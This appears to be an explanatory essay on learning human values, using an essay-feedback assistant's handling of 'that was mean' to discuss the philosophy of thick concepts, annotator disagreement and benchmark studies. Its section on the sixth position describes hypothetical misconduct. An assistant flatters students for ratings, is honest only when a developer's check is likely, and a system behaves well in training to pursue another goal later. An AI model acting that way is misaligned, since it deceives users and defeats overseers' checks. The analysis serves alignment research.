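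In the example of the three students, how much the ambiguity matters depends on the assistant's task. Any of the three pairs will work for predicting the next complaint, because they all predict the same remarks, but an assistant that has to write a better comment can't use just any pair, because the kind student and the contrary student need opposite comments. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes a similar contrast between physics and preferences. A theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts is silly, but engineers could use it safely. Two theories of what people want can also make identical predictions, but a machine that acts on the wrong one may do great harm. A commenter gives the example of heroin. People who try it tend to want more, so a machine might conclude that everyone wants heroin and that avoiding it is a mistake.

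*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes handling any remaining ambiguity by making a choice that is robust across all the reward functions that fit. This is useful once shared assumptions have ruled out the absurd ones. If the contrary student is still possible, the best an assistant can guarantee is the mixture of kind and harsh comments. Once that student is ruled out, it may find a comment that is acceptable on all the likely readings, such as a gently worded one with some praise and an explanation of the C.

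This reply is persuasive for a writing assistant that works with familiar students and can correct its mistakes. It becomes weaker as the system gains influence over which cases arise. Hibbard's machine, for example, would not have encountered microscopic smiley faces until it could make them.

### What would count as success

Explaining past complaints is too easy a test, since the contrary student passes it. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) sets a stricter test, in which the system makes recommendations in new decision problems and researchers compare them with the best choices given the person's true preferences. Researchers can do this in an experiment like the shape game, where they assigned the values themselves, but they have no such answer key for the student.

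A practical substitute, as with the persona vector for meanness, is to choose new cases in which the likely readings disagree. A developer might show a student a gentle comment that misjudges the essay, a blunt comment that judges it correctly, and a polite sneer. An assistant that has understood "mean" should predict which of these the student will object to, and why. It should also predict what the student would say a week later, after rereading the essay. If the later answer differs, the developer has to choose which one counts, and that choice is again a normative assumption.

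People can also judge the system's account of them directly. In experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people consistently endorsed the resulting account more when they could give feedback in their own words. Predictive accuracy also improved, but less consistently. People readily endorse flattering accounts, so their endorsement is most informative when the account also predicts choices they haven't yet made.

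None of these tests requires a single correct description of the student's values, and Steiner doubts that one exists. People have no exact definition of a heap, and what they call a heap depends on the situation, but this rarely causes trouble because nobody expects heaps to have a hidden essence. He thinks judgements of what is good depend on context in the same way. An assistant could then meet a reasonable standard by agreeing with the student where the student has a settled view and asking where the student has none.

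## The view that "mean" cannot be turned into a description

The fifth position is that mean comments may have nothing in common except that they are mean. A developer who trains a system to spot them hopes that they share some pattern, however complicated, that the system can find without understanding why anyone minds them. If there is no such pattern, the system must understand what is bad about meanness before it can recognise new examples.

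### Words that describe and judge at once

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" for such words in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He thought that the world guides their use and that they guide action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains. A comment has to be unkind in some way to be mean, so a student's dislike of it isn't enough. If it is unkind, the assistant usually has a reason to write differently. Williams used "thin" for words that only express a judgment, such as "bad".

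In 1958, Philippa Foot argued that a thick word like "rude" can follow from a description. In her example, anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. If she was right, a developer might write a similar rule for "mean", such as "a remark is mean if it causes hurt by showing disregard for someone's feelings".

A common reply applies the reasoning about "rude" to "lewd". Anyone who accepts that something is an overt sexual display would then have to call it lewd, and so condemn it. But plenty of people recognise overt sexual displays and see nothing wrong with them. Foot answered that refusing to use a word doesn't stop it from applying, just as a dried plum is still a prune even if somebody won't call it one.

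Her rule wouldn't help the essay assistant much in any case, because deciding whether a comment shows disregard for a student's feelings is about as hard as deciding whether it is mean.

### McDowell's outsider

R. M. Hare, a philosopher of moral language, thought that every thick word has two separable parts. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, paraphrases the idea roughly as "this has qualities A, B and C, and I disapprove of it because of them". John McDowell attacked this account in 1981 by asking readers to imagine a close-knit community with its own idea of some virtue, and an outsider who watches how its members use the word for it. The outsider doesn't have to share their admiration for the virtue, but also doesn't try to understand it. McDowell asked whether this person could work out which new actions the community would use the word for.

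Applied to "mean", the argument goes like this:

1. If "mean" consists of a neutral description and a negative judgement, and the description fits exactly the things that are mean, then someone could learn the description alone.
2. That person could apply "mean" correctly to new cases without understanding what is bad about meanness.
3. Nobody could do that.
4. So "mean" doesn't come apart into a judgement and a neutral description that fits exactly the same things.

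Most of the dispute is about the third step. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples that other philosophers have used to support it. Margaret Little pointed out that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while causing pain with a spinal tap is not. It is hard to say what the first three share, or why the fourth differs, without using the idea of cruelty.

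Simon Kirchin's example shows how further facts can keep changing the verdict. Refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it may be cruel. If the refusal protects her teeth, it may be kind. But if somebody has just hurt her feelings and she needs comforting, sharing may be kinder. The verdict on the blunt comment about the essay could change in the same way if the student had asked for frankness, and change again if the student was too exhausted to mean it.

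Philosophers call this lack of a common neutral pattern "shapelessness". McDowell accepted that two actions can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other respect. So someone with unlimited time could list every possible cruel act in neutral terms. But the list might not reveal why those acts belong together. In that case, someone who had read the first thousand entries wouldn't know how to continue it.

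Evaluative words may be shapeless, but McDowell didn't prove that any particular word is. He claimed only to be removing a "prejudice" against the idea. Väyrynen found no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and the strongest conclusion he found anyone openly defending was that evaluative words are shapeless for all we know.

### Keeping the description and the judgement apart

Hare imagined the outsider as a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness but has seen which people others call kind. If someone new had very similar qualities, he thought the outsider would have no difficulty predicting that others would call this person kind too.

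Blomberg objects that Hare assumed the point in dispute, that kind people share some neutral quality from which the hard-bitten person can extrapolate. Hare also wrote as if his opponents thought the outsider had to share the community's values, which both McDowell and Williams had denied. Williams said that an observer could anticipate how people use a word without sharing their values, but would have to "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point". Blomberg finds this unclear too, because neither philosopher explained how grasping the point of a judgement in imagination differs from accepting it. He thinks both sides rely on intuition, but that Hare has more to prove, because Hare needed a neutral description for every thick word, while McDowell needed only one word that lacks such a description.

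Simon Blackburn conceded more to McDowell. He agreed that the outsider might fail with words such as "funny" and "gross", but thought people could still use these words consistently. On his account, consistency requires people to worry when they react differently to two things and can't find a difference between them. The things they call "gross" don't have to belong to one natural kind. A teacher who calls one blunt comment mean and another helpful should therefore be able to point to a difference between them, but doesn't need a rule that covers every comment.

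Blackburn also believed that many thick words, including "cruel" and "courageous", have a recognisable descriptive shape, and that such words are easier to teach. He also had a moral reason for keeping description and evaluation separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he discussed people who call grown women "cute", and who admire or envy them for seeming infantile and unthreatening. He argued that to criticise this attitude, we must be able to separate the appearance from the admiration.

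Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) accepted that the outsider would fail, but explained the failure without giving up the separation. Their analyses were of "distributively just" and "courageous". Adapted to the student's word, the first pattern would be:

x is mean = x is bad, and x has certain properties, concerning how it treats someone's feelings, that make anything with those properties bad.

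The outsider can learn from the definition that meanness concerns how people treat each other's feelings, but not which properties make an action mean. To find those properties, the outsider has to know which ways of treating people's feelings are bad.

Their second pattern puts another judgement inside the description. A courageous act, in their example, accepts harm or risk for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. A matching definition of "mean" might be:

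x is mean = x is bad, and x hurts someone for the sake of something not worth the hurt, where this makes any act that does so bad.

A harsh comment that saves the student from failing would then not be mean, but the same comment made to amuse the class would be. The outsider can see that both comments hurt, but can't tell which is mean without a view about what justifies hurting someone.

This is a good answer to McDowell. It shows that a word can have separable parts even if no neutral checklist picks out what the word applies to. But it doesn't give a developer a checklist, because it doesn't specify the part that a rule would have to supply. It does affect how much a machine could carry over from one word to another. If Elstein and Hurka are right, a system that has learned which ways of treating feelings are bad can reuse that knowledge for "cold", "rude" and "cruel". If these words can't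 be divided into parts, the system may have to learn much more about each one separately.

### Judgements that come from use

The most widely accepted view is that the judgement is part of the meaning of "mean". Blackburn sometimes suggested that speakers only imply it. Pekka Väyrynen, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, has developed another theory, in which people convey the judgement by using the word. His evidence comes from how thick words work in sentences.

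The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a strong example in favor of the usual view. Someone calls it cruel to mock an insecure person for amusement, then adds that there is nothing bad about it. This sounds like a contradiction, which is easy to explain if "cruel" means something bad. Other sentences are harder for this view to explain. People who see no special value in sexual restraint don't like to say "Isolde is chaste", but they are equally reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask "Is Isolde chaste?" Neither of these asserts that she is chaste, yet both seem to convey approval of chastity. A teacher who believes in blunt feedback may be similarly reluctant to say whether a comment was mean, because answering "yes" would mean admitting a fault and answering "no" would suggest that the comment was gentle.

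In some cases the word carries no judgement at all. Someone might say that a carnival was fun but "just wasn't lewd", and hope that next year's will be. If condemnation were part of the meaning of "lewd", this remark should sound incoherent, but to many speakers it doesn't.

Väyrynen concludes that speakers normally take for granted that lewd or cruel things are bad, and their main point is that something is lewd or cruel. The judgement that it is bad becomes the main point when somebody challenges it. This account fits the student's complaint, "That was mean", less well than it fits a passing description, because the judgement may well be the student's main point from the start.

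The linguistic evidence also isn't firm enough for him to settle the matter. Brent Kyle has explained the chastity examples while keeping the judgement in the word's meaning. In 2021, Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter tested whether speakers can directly cancel the judgement, as in "that was selfish, but I don't mean it was bad in any way". People found such sentences odd, but both theories predict that.

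If Väyrynen is right, the judgement needn't help determine which comments are mean, and an outsider could in principle learn the word without it. But he thinks neutral paraphrases of thick words are rarely available, perhaps because the standards for applying them shift with the context. For example, how offensive a remark must be to count as rude may depend on where someone makes it.

Väyrynen argues that words are often hard to define in independent terms, whether or not they are evaluative. Philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" and "red" this way, and it is hard to say which things are painful without using the idea of pain. So the failure to define "cruel" doesn't show that its evaluative side prevents a definition. McDowell might accept the comparison, since he thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on training in a human practice. But then "mean" would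 be no more of an obstacle to a machine than "horse", which programs already learn from examples.

### What a language model's success would show

Suppose a language model sorted new comments into mean and not mean, and students agreed with it as often as they agreed with one another. Debbie Roberts, who defends the idea of shapelessness, thought it implausible that an outsider could "mimic the practice of insiders" without engaging with their judgements. A program with no feelings seems to be such an outsider, so its success would appear to refute her.

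That depends on whether the model is outside the practice. It has learned from an enormous number of stories, quarrels, apologies and reviews in which people explain what was mean and why it hurt. Williams's observer anticipates how people use a word by grasping its point in imagination. A model that can predict why a student felt humiliated may be doing something comparable, in which case McDowell and Williams would have expected it to succeed. Their critics could fairly complain that the argument becomes very hard to test if anything that applies the word correctly counts as having grasped its point.

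A more revealing experiment would train a model on text without evaluative words or accounts of people's reactions, then show it comments labelled "mean" and "not mean". If it handled new cases as well as an ordinary model, that would be strong evidence against McDowell's third step. The experiment would be difficult to run because so much human writing contains judgements. A model could learn something about meanness even from a plain report that a pupil stopped coming to class after the teacher read out her essay.

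A trained model doesn't make the experiment unnecessary. The model is arguably a neutral description of "mean", since it is a program that turns text into a label and its arithmetic has no terms for good or bad. But McDowell already allowed that mean acts could form a complete list in neutral terms, and a program that generates the labels is a compact version of such a list. He asked whether the items have anything in common that someone could understand without the evaluation. Blomberg reports that Jonathan Dancy argued in 1998 that neural networks show how a natural creature could master a shapeless concept, so a network's success wouldn't prove that the concept has a shape. A persona vector for meanness wouldn't settle the question either, because researchers find the vector by starting from an evaluative description of the trait.

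Tests on a limited number of comments can also miss a model's mistakes. A model that mislabels 1% of comments has about a 5% chance of labeling 300 of them correctly. Its mistakes may also be concentrated in the unusual cases McDowell cared about, where people themselves have to stop and think.

Some philosophers would deny that the model had applied the word at all. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meanings only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. They also reject the reply that relations among concepts are enough for meaning, a view close to Pock and colleagues' definition of a concept. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so a better score on a labelling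 test is unlikely to settle them.

A developer may not need to wait for an answer, because a model that reliably marks the comments students would find mean is useful whether or not it means anything by the label. The doubts matter more when the students themselves haven't settled on how to use the word, because the model then has no established practice to copy.

### People who disagree about what is mean

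McDowell's example assumed a "reasonably cohesive moral community". An assistant's users don't form one, and it takes some effort to get even a small group of trained people to agree. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) collected 16,123 English comments from 12 Reddit forums and had at least three people label the moral concerns in each. One of their categories covered care and harm, with meanness among its vices. Another, "thin morality", was for judgements that didn't clearly point to any particular moral concern, much like Williams's thin words. Labelling the concerns a comment expresses requires similar judgements to deciding whether the comment is itself mean, though the tasks are different.

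Twenty-seven undergraduates trained for two months, and Trager and colleagues chose five of them to do most of the labelling, partly because their labels agreed reliably with other people's. These five leaned liberal and came from families with higher incomes than the American average. The researchers thought political views would matter little for labelling hotel reviews as positive or negative, but could substantially affect how people label expressions of justice and respect. Agreement within such a group is therefore a poor guide to agreement among the public. The researchers also warned that pushing for more agreement could hide real variation in moral judgement.

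Measures of agreement need some care as well. A common one is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people label 100 comments, and each person calls the same number of them mean:

| How common mean comments are | Both say "mean" | They disagree | Both say "not mean" | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
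| Rare | 5 | 10 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Common | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |

Kappa is lower in the first row because two people who rarely say "mean" would agree most of the time by chance. Moral language was rare in the Reddit comments, so Trager and colleagues also used a version of kappa that adjusts for this, which would give 0.80 in both rows. That seems fair to the labellers, but in the first row they agreed on only five of the 15 comments that either of them called mean, and those 15 are the ones an assistant most needs to get right.

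Developers often reduce such labels to a majority vote, which hides the source of the disagreement. In Trager and colleagues' tallies, a label counts if at least half of the people who read the comment chose it, so two out of four is enough. If 40 of 100 people call a blunt comment mean, they may be people who would answer differently tomorrow, or they may be all the students in a group with 60 teachers. The majority vote is "not mean" in both cases, but in the second every student disagrees with it.

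Disagreements of this kind can also have different causes. Two people may have different situations in mind, which an assistant could resolve by asking about the situation. They may have learned somewhat different concepts from the people around them, in which case the assistant would have to learn how this student uses the word. Or they may share a concept but disagree about whether this comment falls under it. One of them may then be wrong, and resolving the disagreement would take another look at the comment and perhaps an argument about it.

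### The standards of a role

"This would probably earn a C" can be a mean thing for a friend to say to someone who wanted encouragement, but saying it is part of an examiner's job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) build a general proposal on differences of this kind in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences don't capture the thick content of human values, and that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant.

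A role can fill in some of what Elstein and Hurka's definition leaves blank. An examiner owes the student an accurate mark and reasons for it, so a low mark on a weak essay isn't mean. Mocking the essay in front of other students is still mean, because nothing in an examiner's work requires it. A tutor has more reason than an examiner to choose the right moment, and a friend might reasonably not mention the mark at all. The assistant would need to know which role it has before it could judge whether its own comment was mean.

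This also means a student and a teacher don't have to agree on whether a particular comment was mean. They may never agree, but both might accept that an assistant acting as an examiner should explain every criticism and never ridicule the writer. If the assistant followed both rules and the student still called the comment mean, it could take the complaint seriously without concluding that it should have given a higher mark.

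The obvious objection is that somebody still has to choose the standards, including how to count people's judgments, and nothing about a comment determines that choice. Suppose 60% of students and 20% of teachers think a blunt comment is unacceptable. If 1,000 students and 20 teachers each have one vote, 59% of voters reject it. If students and teachers count equally as groups, the figure is 40%, and the comment is allowed.

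Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on the standards. They also expect different systems to serve different purposes, so people don't have to settle on one standard for every assistant. A defender can add that teachers and examiners have argued for generations about how to give criticism, and a developer can begin with what they worked out.

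These answers make the choice less arbitrary, but someone still has to decide who has a stake and what happens when negotiations fail. A company that can release the product anyway also has more power in those negotiations than a student does. Inherited standards can also be bad. Williams thought that when people step back from their practices and ask whether to continue them in the same way, they often disturb or replace the concepts they started with. A role needs some way to change when students or teachers rethink it like this.

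The standards will also contain thick words, such as "fair" and "respectful" for an examiner and "tactful" for a tutor. If McDowell is right about "mean", a system can't apply these words from a neutral description either. It would need examples of tactful and tactless tutoring, and enough understanding of why tutors value tact to recognise tactful tutoring on an essay unlike any in the examples.

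## The view that understanding what people mean is not the hard part

People who hold the sixth position expect any sufficiently capable system to work out what people mean. They worry that an assistant could understand exactly why tutors value tact, for example, and use that understanding for some other purpose, as a con artist would.

Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the point as a riddle in a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". Someone summons a superintelligent genie, wishes for their values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. Being superintelligent, the genie was smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built it to be malicious, so the disaster seems impossible. Bensinger's answer is that the genie understood the wish but had no goal of granting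 it.

### When knowing makes no difference

A standard rule for choosing actions makes the argument easier to follow. A system that pursues a goal picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(θ) × U(a, θ)

Here θ is something the developer may have meant, P(θ) is the probability the system assigns to it, and Σ sums over all the possibilities. U scores each action by how well it serves the system's own goal. In an assistance game, U depends on θ, so learning what the developer meant can change the choice. If U doesn't depend on θ, the probabilities add up to 1 and don't affect the choice.

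Suppose training has left the essay assistant with the goal of getting high ratings from students, who rate flattering comments 4.4 out of 5 on average and honest ones 3.1. Flattery serves that goal better whether the assistant is 50% or 99% sure that the developer wants honesty.

An assistant that takes orders literally fails because it misunderstands them. It interprets "praise the essay" as covering bad essays too, so it would give the wrong answer if asked what the developer wanted, and a better reading of the instruction would fix its behaviour. The assistant that optimizes for ratings would give the right answer and still flatter the student.

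The assistant can still use what it knows about the developer. Suppose the developer rereads some of its comments to students and changes the rating of any flattering one to zero. Flattery then earns a higher average rating than honesty only if the chance of a check is below about 30%. Better understanding of what the developer wants would make the assistant's goal harder to detect, because it could tell which comments would fail a check, be honest when a check is likely, and flatter students the rest of the time.

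Bensinger argued that programmers can't avoid the problem by telling the system to do what people mean, because they have to build this instruction in before the system is clever enough to interpret it. They can't ask the finished superintelligence how they should have built it, and if they found code that made a system care about their true intentions, they would already have solved the problem.

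Bensinger was thinking of programmers who write a goal in code at the start. A language model, however, learns roughly what "honest" means before anyone trains it to be honest, which weakens his point about timing. But developers still have to make the model's conduct depend on honesty rather than on something that usually goes with it, such as high ratings.

### Loosemore's objection

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure, which puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that such a machine would be incoherent. He thought the story depended on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the AI can't consider that its own reasoning may have gone wrong. He argued that any intelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that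 it has to cut its searches short.

Loosemore imagined the programmers telling the nanny that its plan conflicts with their intentions and must come from a design error. The story works only if the nanny replies, "I don't care." He expected a real machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. In a version he posted online, he said only that the redesigned machine would "(probably)" be safer.

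The programmers could be telling the nanny that it is wrong about what they want, or that it is pursuing something they don't want. The first is a claim about the world, and a coherent machine should take their word as strong evidence for it. The nanny can agree completely with the second and carry on, because none of its beliefs is false. A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion of the paper, made much the same distinction. An AI can be humble about all its beliefs and still have no way to conclude that its goal is mistaken.

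People, too, can understand a purpose without adopting it. In 2017, MIRI researchers pointed out that people don't start objecting to contraceptives when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and this isn't usually considered illogical.

Loosemore's objection works against some designs. If the nanny's goal is whatever its programmers meant by "happiness", the drip is a misreading, and the nanny should accept the correction. If its goal is to produce a certain brain chemistry, the drip achieves that goal and there is no misreading to correct. This argument about goals doesn't need to assume infallibility, though Loosemore insisted that his opponents did assume it, and reported that Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers he was criticising, had accepted this in conversation.

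The same distinction helps in assessing a safeguard that Loosemore defended, code that makes the AI check its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky had repeated his warning that an AI built to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that was supposed to check before acting would do this without checking first. His question is fair if checking is a rule the AI must follow before acting, but not if satisfying the programmers is itself the goal.

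Loosemore also doubted that anyone would build a mind around one explicit goal. He preferred systems that balance many weak constraints, and gave people as an existing example. Language models resemble these systems more than they resemble the AI nanny in his argument. Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, wrote that Loosemore's point was important but that it took him long discussions to see it. However, many people understand what others want from them and still do something else.

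Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who wrote the Quanta article about the Roomba, has a different objection. She doubts that a machine could become superintelligent while still depending on humans to give it goals. In people, intelligence is closely tied to goals, values and social surroundings, and she expects a generally intelligent machine to develop its goals through its own upbringing.

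Her objection concerns where goals come from, so distinguishing a false belief from a missing goal doesn't answer it. If she is right, a model that learns from human culture may pick up some human goals along with its understanding. That would be encouraging, but it wouldn't ensure that these were the goals its developers wanted. People with similar upbringings want very different things, and any difficulty developers have in inserting bad goals would apply to good ones too.

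### What GPT-4 was evidence of

In 2023 the argument turned to what people had predicted. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, held that OpenAI's GPT-4 had made one part of the problem look easier than MIRI had expected. He separated three achievements:

- A system understands human values, but people may be unable to use what it knows, because it could lie or stay silent.
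- People have an explicit function that tells them how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could.
- A system cares about that function and tries to maximise it.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that GPT-4 might not care about human values. But he argued that people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer, which he thought MIRI had said would be hard to achieve.

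One of his main examples was Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a parable about a device that produces whatever outcome its user specifies. The user wants to save their mother from a burning building and wishes for her to be far from its centre, so the device throws her out. The device also has a Regret Button, and gives a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses it. A burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button. An essay assistant that avoids complaints by making them impossible would work the same way.

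Barnett and his critics read the old texts differently:

| What Barnett quoted | What he took it to show | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| The burning building | It is hard to put everything a person wants into a wish | A complicated wish is harder to get into an AI's preferences, even if the AI can predict it |
| A 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares, in which Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods a room because its objective left things out | Specifying the objective is a problem in itself | Even a small task is hard to turn into a goal that is safe to maximise |
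| Soares's 2016 paper on value learning, which says that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy | The extraction was supposed to be hard | The abstract warns that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and not act on them |

Yudkowsky wrote that getting something into an AI's preferences "is different from getting it into the AI's predictive model", and that MIRI had always been talking about the preferences. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine if anyone could build one but give no reason to expect one soon. Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a function like Barnett's an important part of the problem.

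Barnett answered with a page from Arbital, an online reference work, which he assumed Yudkowsky had written. The page describes a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value", and says that having one would probably solve the whole problem. That claim is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's reply. But such a function would require much more than the judgement of an ordinary person, which is all that Barnett claimed for GPT-4 and its near successors.

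People disagree about how much more is needed. Barnett pointed out that Yudkowsky had said he wasn't asking for perfect alignment. Soares thought that even people can't directly name something safe for a superintelligence to maximise, although careful people might do it indirectly. A model's judgments can be good enough to consult but still not good enough for another system to optimise for. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly gives top marks to one comment in 10,000. A developer who reads ten comments has a 0.1% chance of seeing one of these mistakes, while a system that searches 100,000 comments for the highest score will almost certainly find one.

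Others in the discussion asked whether Barnett's function would at least make caring easier to achieve. A programmer can now describe human values to a machine very briefly by telling it to ask GPT-4 what is good. One critic replied that telling it to phone a random person and ask them would be just as brief. A defender answered that a language model can be part of the system, with full access to its reasoning, whereas a stranger lacks the context and can't keep up.

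According to a further comment, the length of the description matters only relative to the alternatives. Suppose it takes 60 bits to pick out "what people value" among a model's concepts, and 50 bits to pick out "what raters reward". If training favours short descriptions as strongly as the standard simplicity prior does, the goal of pleasing raters is about a thousand times more likely. A better model might need only 20 and 10 bits. Both goals would be much easier to pick out, but the ratio would be the same because the difference is still 10 bits. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

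The deepest disagreement was about whether wrong preferences get corrected the way false beliefs do. One defender of MIRI's position wrote that reality "bites back" against false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but not against wrong preferences. A critic objected that training can penalise whatever developers choose, including bad conduct. The critic seems right about conduct. The defender answered that a system with an unrelated goal might behave well in training because it expected this to serve its goal later, and then there would be nothing to penalise.

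### The argument since 2023

A year later, in a comment on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his point. He wrote that around 2015, people on the forum LessWrong commonly expected an AI to follow a subtly flawed goal to its extreme. He considered this fear misguided for language models, because they usually do what the user meant. This claim is stronger than the one about GPT-4's answers, because it concerns what models do as well as what they can say.

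Seth Herd, reviewing the post, called it extremely important but thought the discussion had failed to make progress. Another reviewer thought MIRI and much of LessWrong had changed their minds without noticing. According to this reviewer, they believed in 2007 that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a usable form, and that it would kill everyone first. One of the MIRI writers Barnett quoted conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to be so skilled with language so early.

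Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that training would leave a superintelligence with strange preferences that nobody chose. They rely on a comparison with evolution, which shaped people who then pursued their own ends, for example by using contraception. The philosopher Will MacAskill criticised the comparison in a review, and Bensinger replied. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms agreed with MacAskill about the comparison, which he thought useful but limited, but not about his conclusion. He thought the most basic difference was that evolution "wasn't trying". Developers are trying, and they can test a model and train it again, so contraception is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

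*More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that Peter Wildeford found the book's central claims overconfident but thought that anyone who wasn't at least a little worried had missed something.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), published on the website of the AI company Mechanize, responds to people who say its authors' work will destroy the world. It criticizes the AI safety community for having no standard argument that they can answer. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had anticipated opponents who accept only empirical evidence.

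The charge in their title is partly justified. MIRI's writers expect the worst failures only in systems at or above human level, so they give little weight to good behaviour by weaker models. But their view also predicts that a system can describe the intended objective correctly while pursuing another, and some researchers have begun to test this on existing models.

A tester would first ask the essay assistant what the developer wants it to do with a weak essay, then check that it can write an honest comment when honesty earns the reward. The first check would catch an assistant that had misread its instructions, and the second would catch one that lacked the skill. Finally, the tester would give the assistant a weak essay from a student who hopes for praise. The view predicts that some assistants will pass both checks and flatter the student anyway, and that making them better at describing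 what the developer wants won't be enough to stop them.

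## Whether models read a vague criticism as people do, and what it adds

The sixth position assumes that a capable system will read people correctly, but the other positions differ on this. If language models have already learned what people mean, a model should read "That was mean" about as well as another person would. People who stress underdetermination can accept that, but they expect both the model and the person to stay unsure until the student says more. If criticism is evidence about hidden preferences, a good learner should also read the same words differently depending on who says them. And if McDowell was right about "mean", an outsider to human practices should find it especially hard to understand words used to judge conduct.

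A model might understand a complaint perfectly and still gain nothing from it, because it would have found the fault anyway.

### Filling in what a speaker leaves out

A vague criticism is like an incomplete instruction because the listener has to fill in something the speaker left out. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, studied incomplete instructions with a block-building game. A speaker might ask for a stack of three green blocks and then for a yellow stack beside it, without saying how tall the yellow one should be. The usual reading is that it should be the same height as the green one.

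The game has two speakers. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a colour or a number only when the usual reading is right. Literal Lisa does so just as often, in 12 of her 20 instructions, but the usual reading is wrong in eight of those 12. After each attempt the builder sees what the speaker wanted, so it can learn how far to trust each of them. The builder also rates its confidence from 1 to 4.

| Model | Usual reading with Pia | Usual reading with Lisa | Drop in confidence with Lisa |
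|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 0.28 |

All three models filled the gaps sensibly without any examples. The people who had played an earlier version of the game also did, but they lost more confidence than any of the models when Lisa left something out. Some kept the usual reading but trusted it less, while others began to guess. GPT-5.1 came closest to this pattern. Gemini's confidence stayed low after it moved on from Lisa to Pia, which rarely happened with people, and Claude hardly reacted to the difference between the speakers.

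In a second version, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. A builder whose guess is right with probability p expects 20p − 10 points from guessing and 5 from asking, so it should ask whenever p is below 75%. That means asking Lisa about every gap, once her habits are clear, and never asking Pia. The scores below, and the two imaginary builders in the last rows, follow from these rules:

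| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Score out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Always takes the usual reading, never asks | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Asks Lisa about every gap | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

None of the models did as well as a builder that ignored the speakers and always took the usual reading. GPT-5.1 had detected that Lisa was unreliable, since its confidence fell, but it still didn't ask her anything. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every gap.

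People did distinguish between the speakers. Of the 80 participants, 40 asked at least one question. Those 40 asked questions in 37.1% of Lisa's rounds and 27.5% of Pia's, although nobody answered them. The comparison isn't exact, because participants only had to type a question to ask it.

For the essay assistant, this skill matters when one student calls every C grade mean and another complains only about real unkindness. The assistant should ask the first student what was wrong but could act on the second student's word. The models' explanations correctly described Pia as easier to follow, but wrongly said that Lisa left out more information, when both left out the same amount. An assistant that made the same mistake would recognize that the first student's complaints were a poor guide but wrongly blame their brevity.

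Bila and colleagues also chose these three models partly because they were less confident about incomplete instructions in a pilot, while two others, Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1, reported full confidence throughout. Newer models may do better than all five. The game is easier than the essay in one respect, because a missing colour has one obvious default, while "mean" has at least six possible readings.

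*Wavelength*, a party game, comes closer to that. One player gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites, and the other guesses it. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), the clue "early winter" stood for 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), and people's guesses averaged 76.3. Over 100 such problems, the strongest models guessed about as accurately as people, and the guesses of the best model in each family usually had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses.

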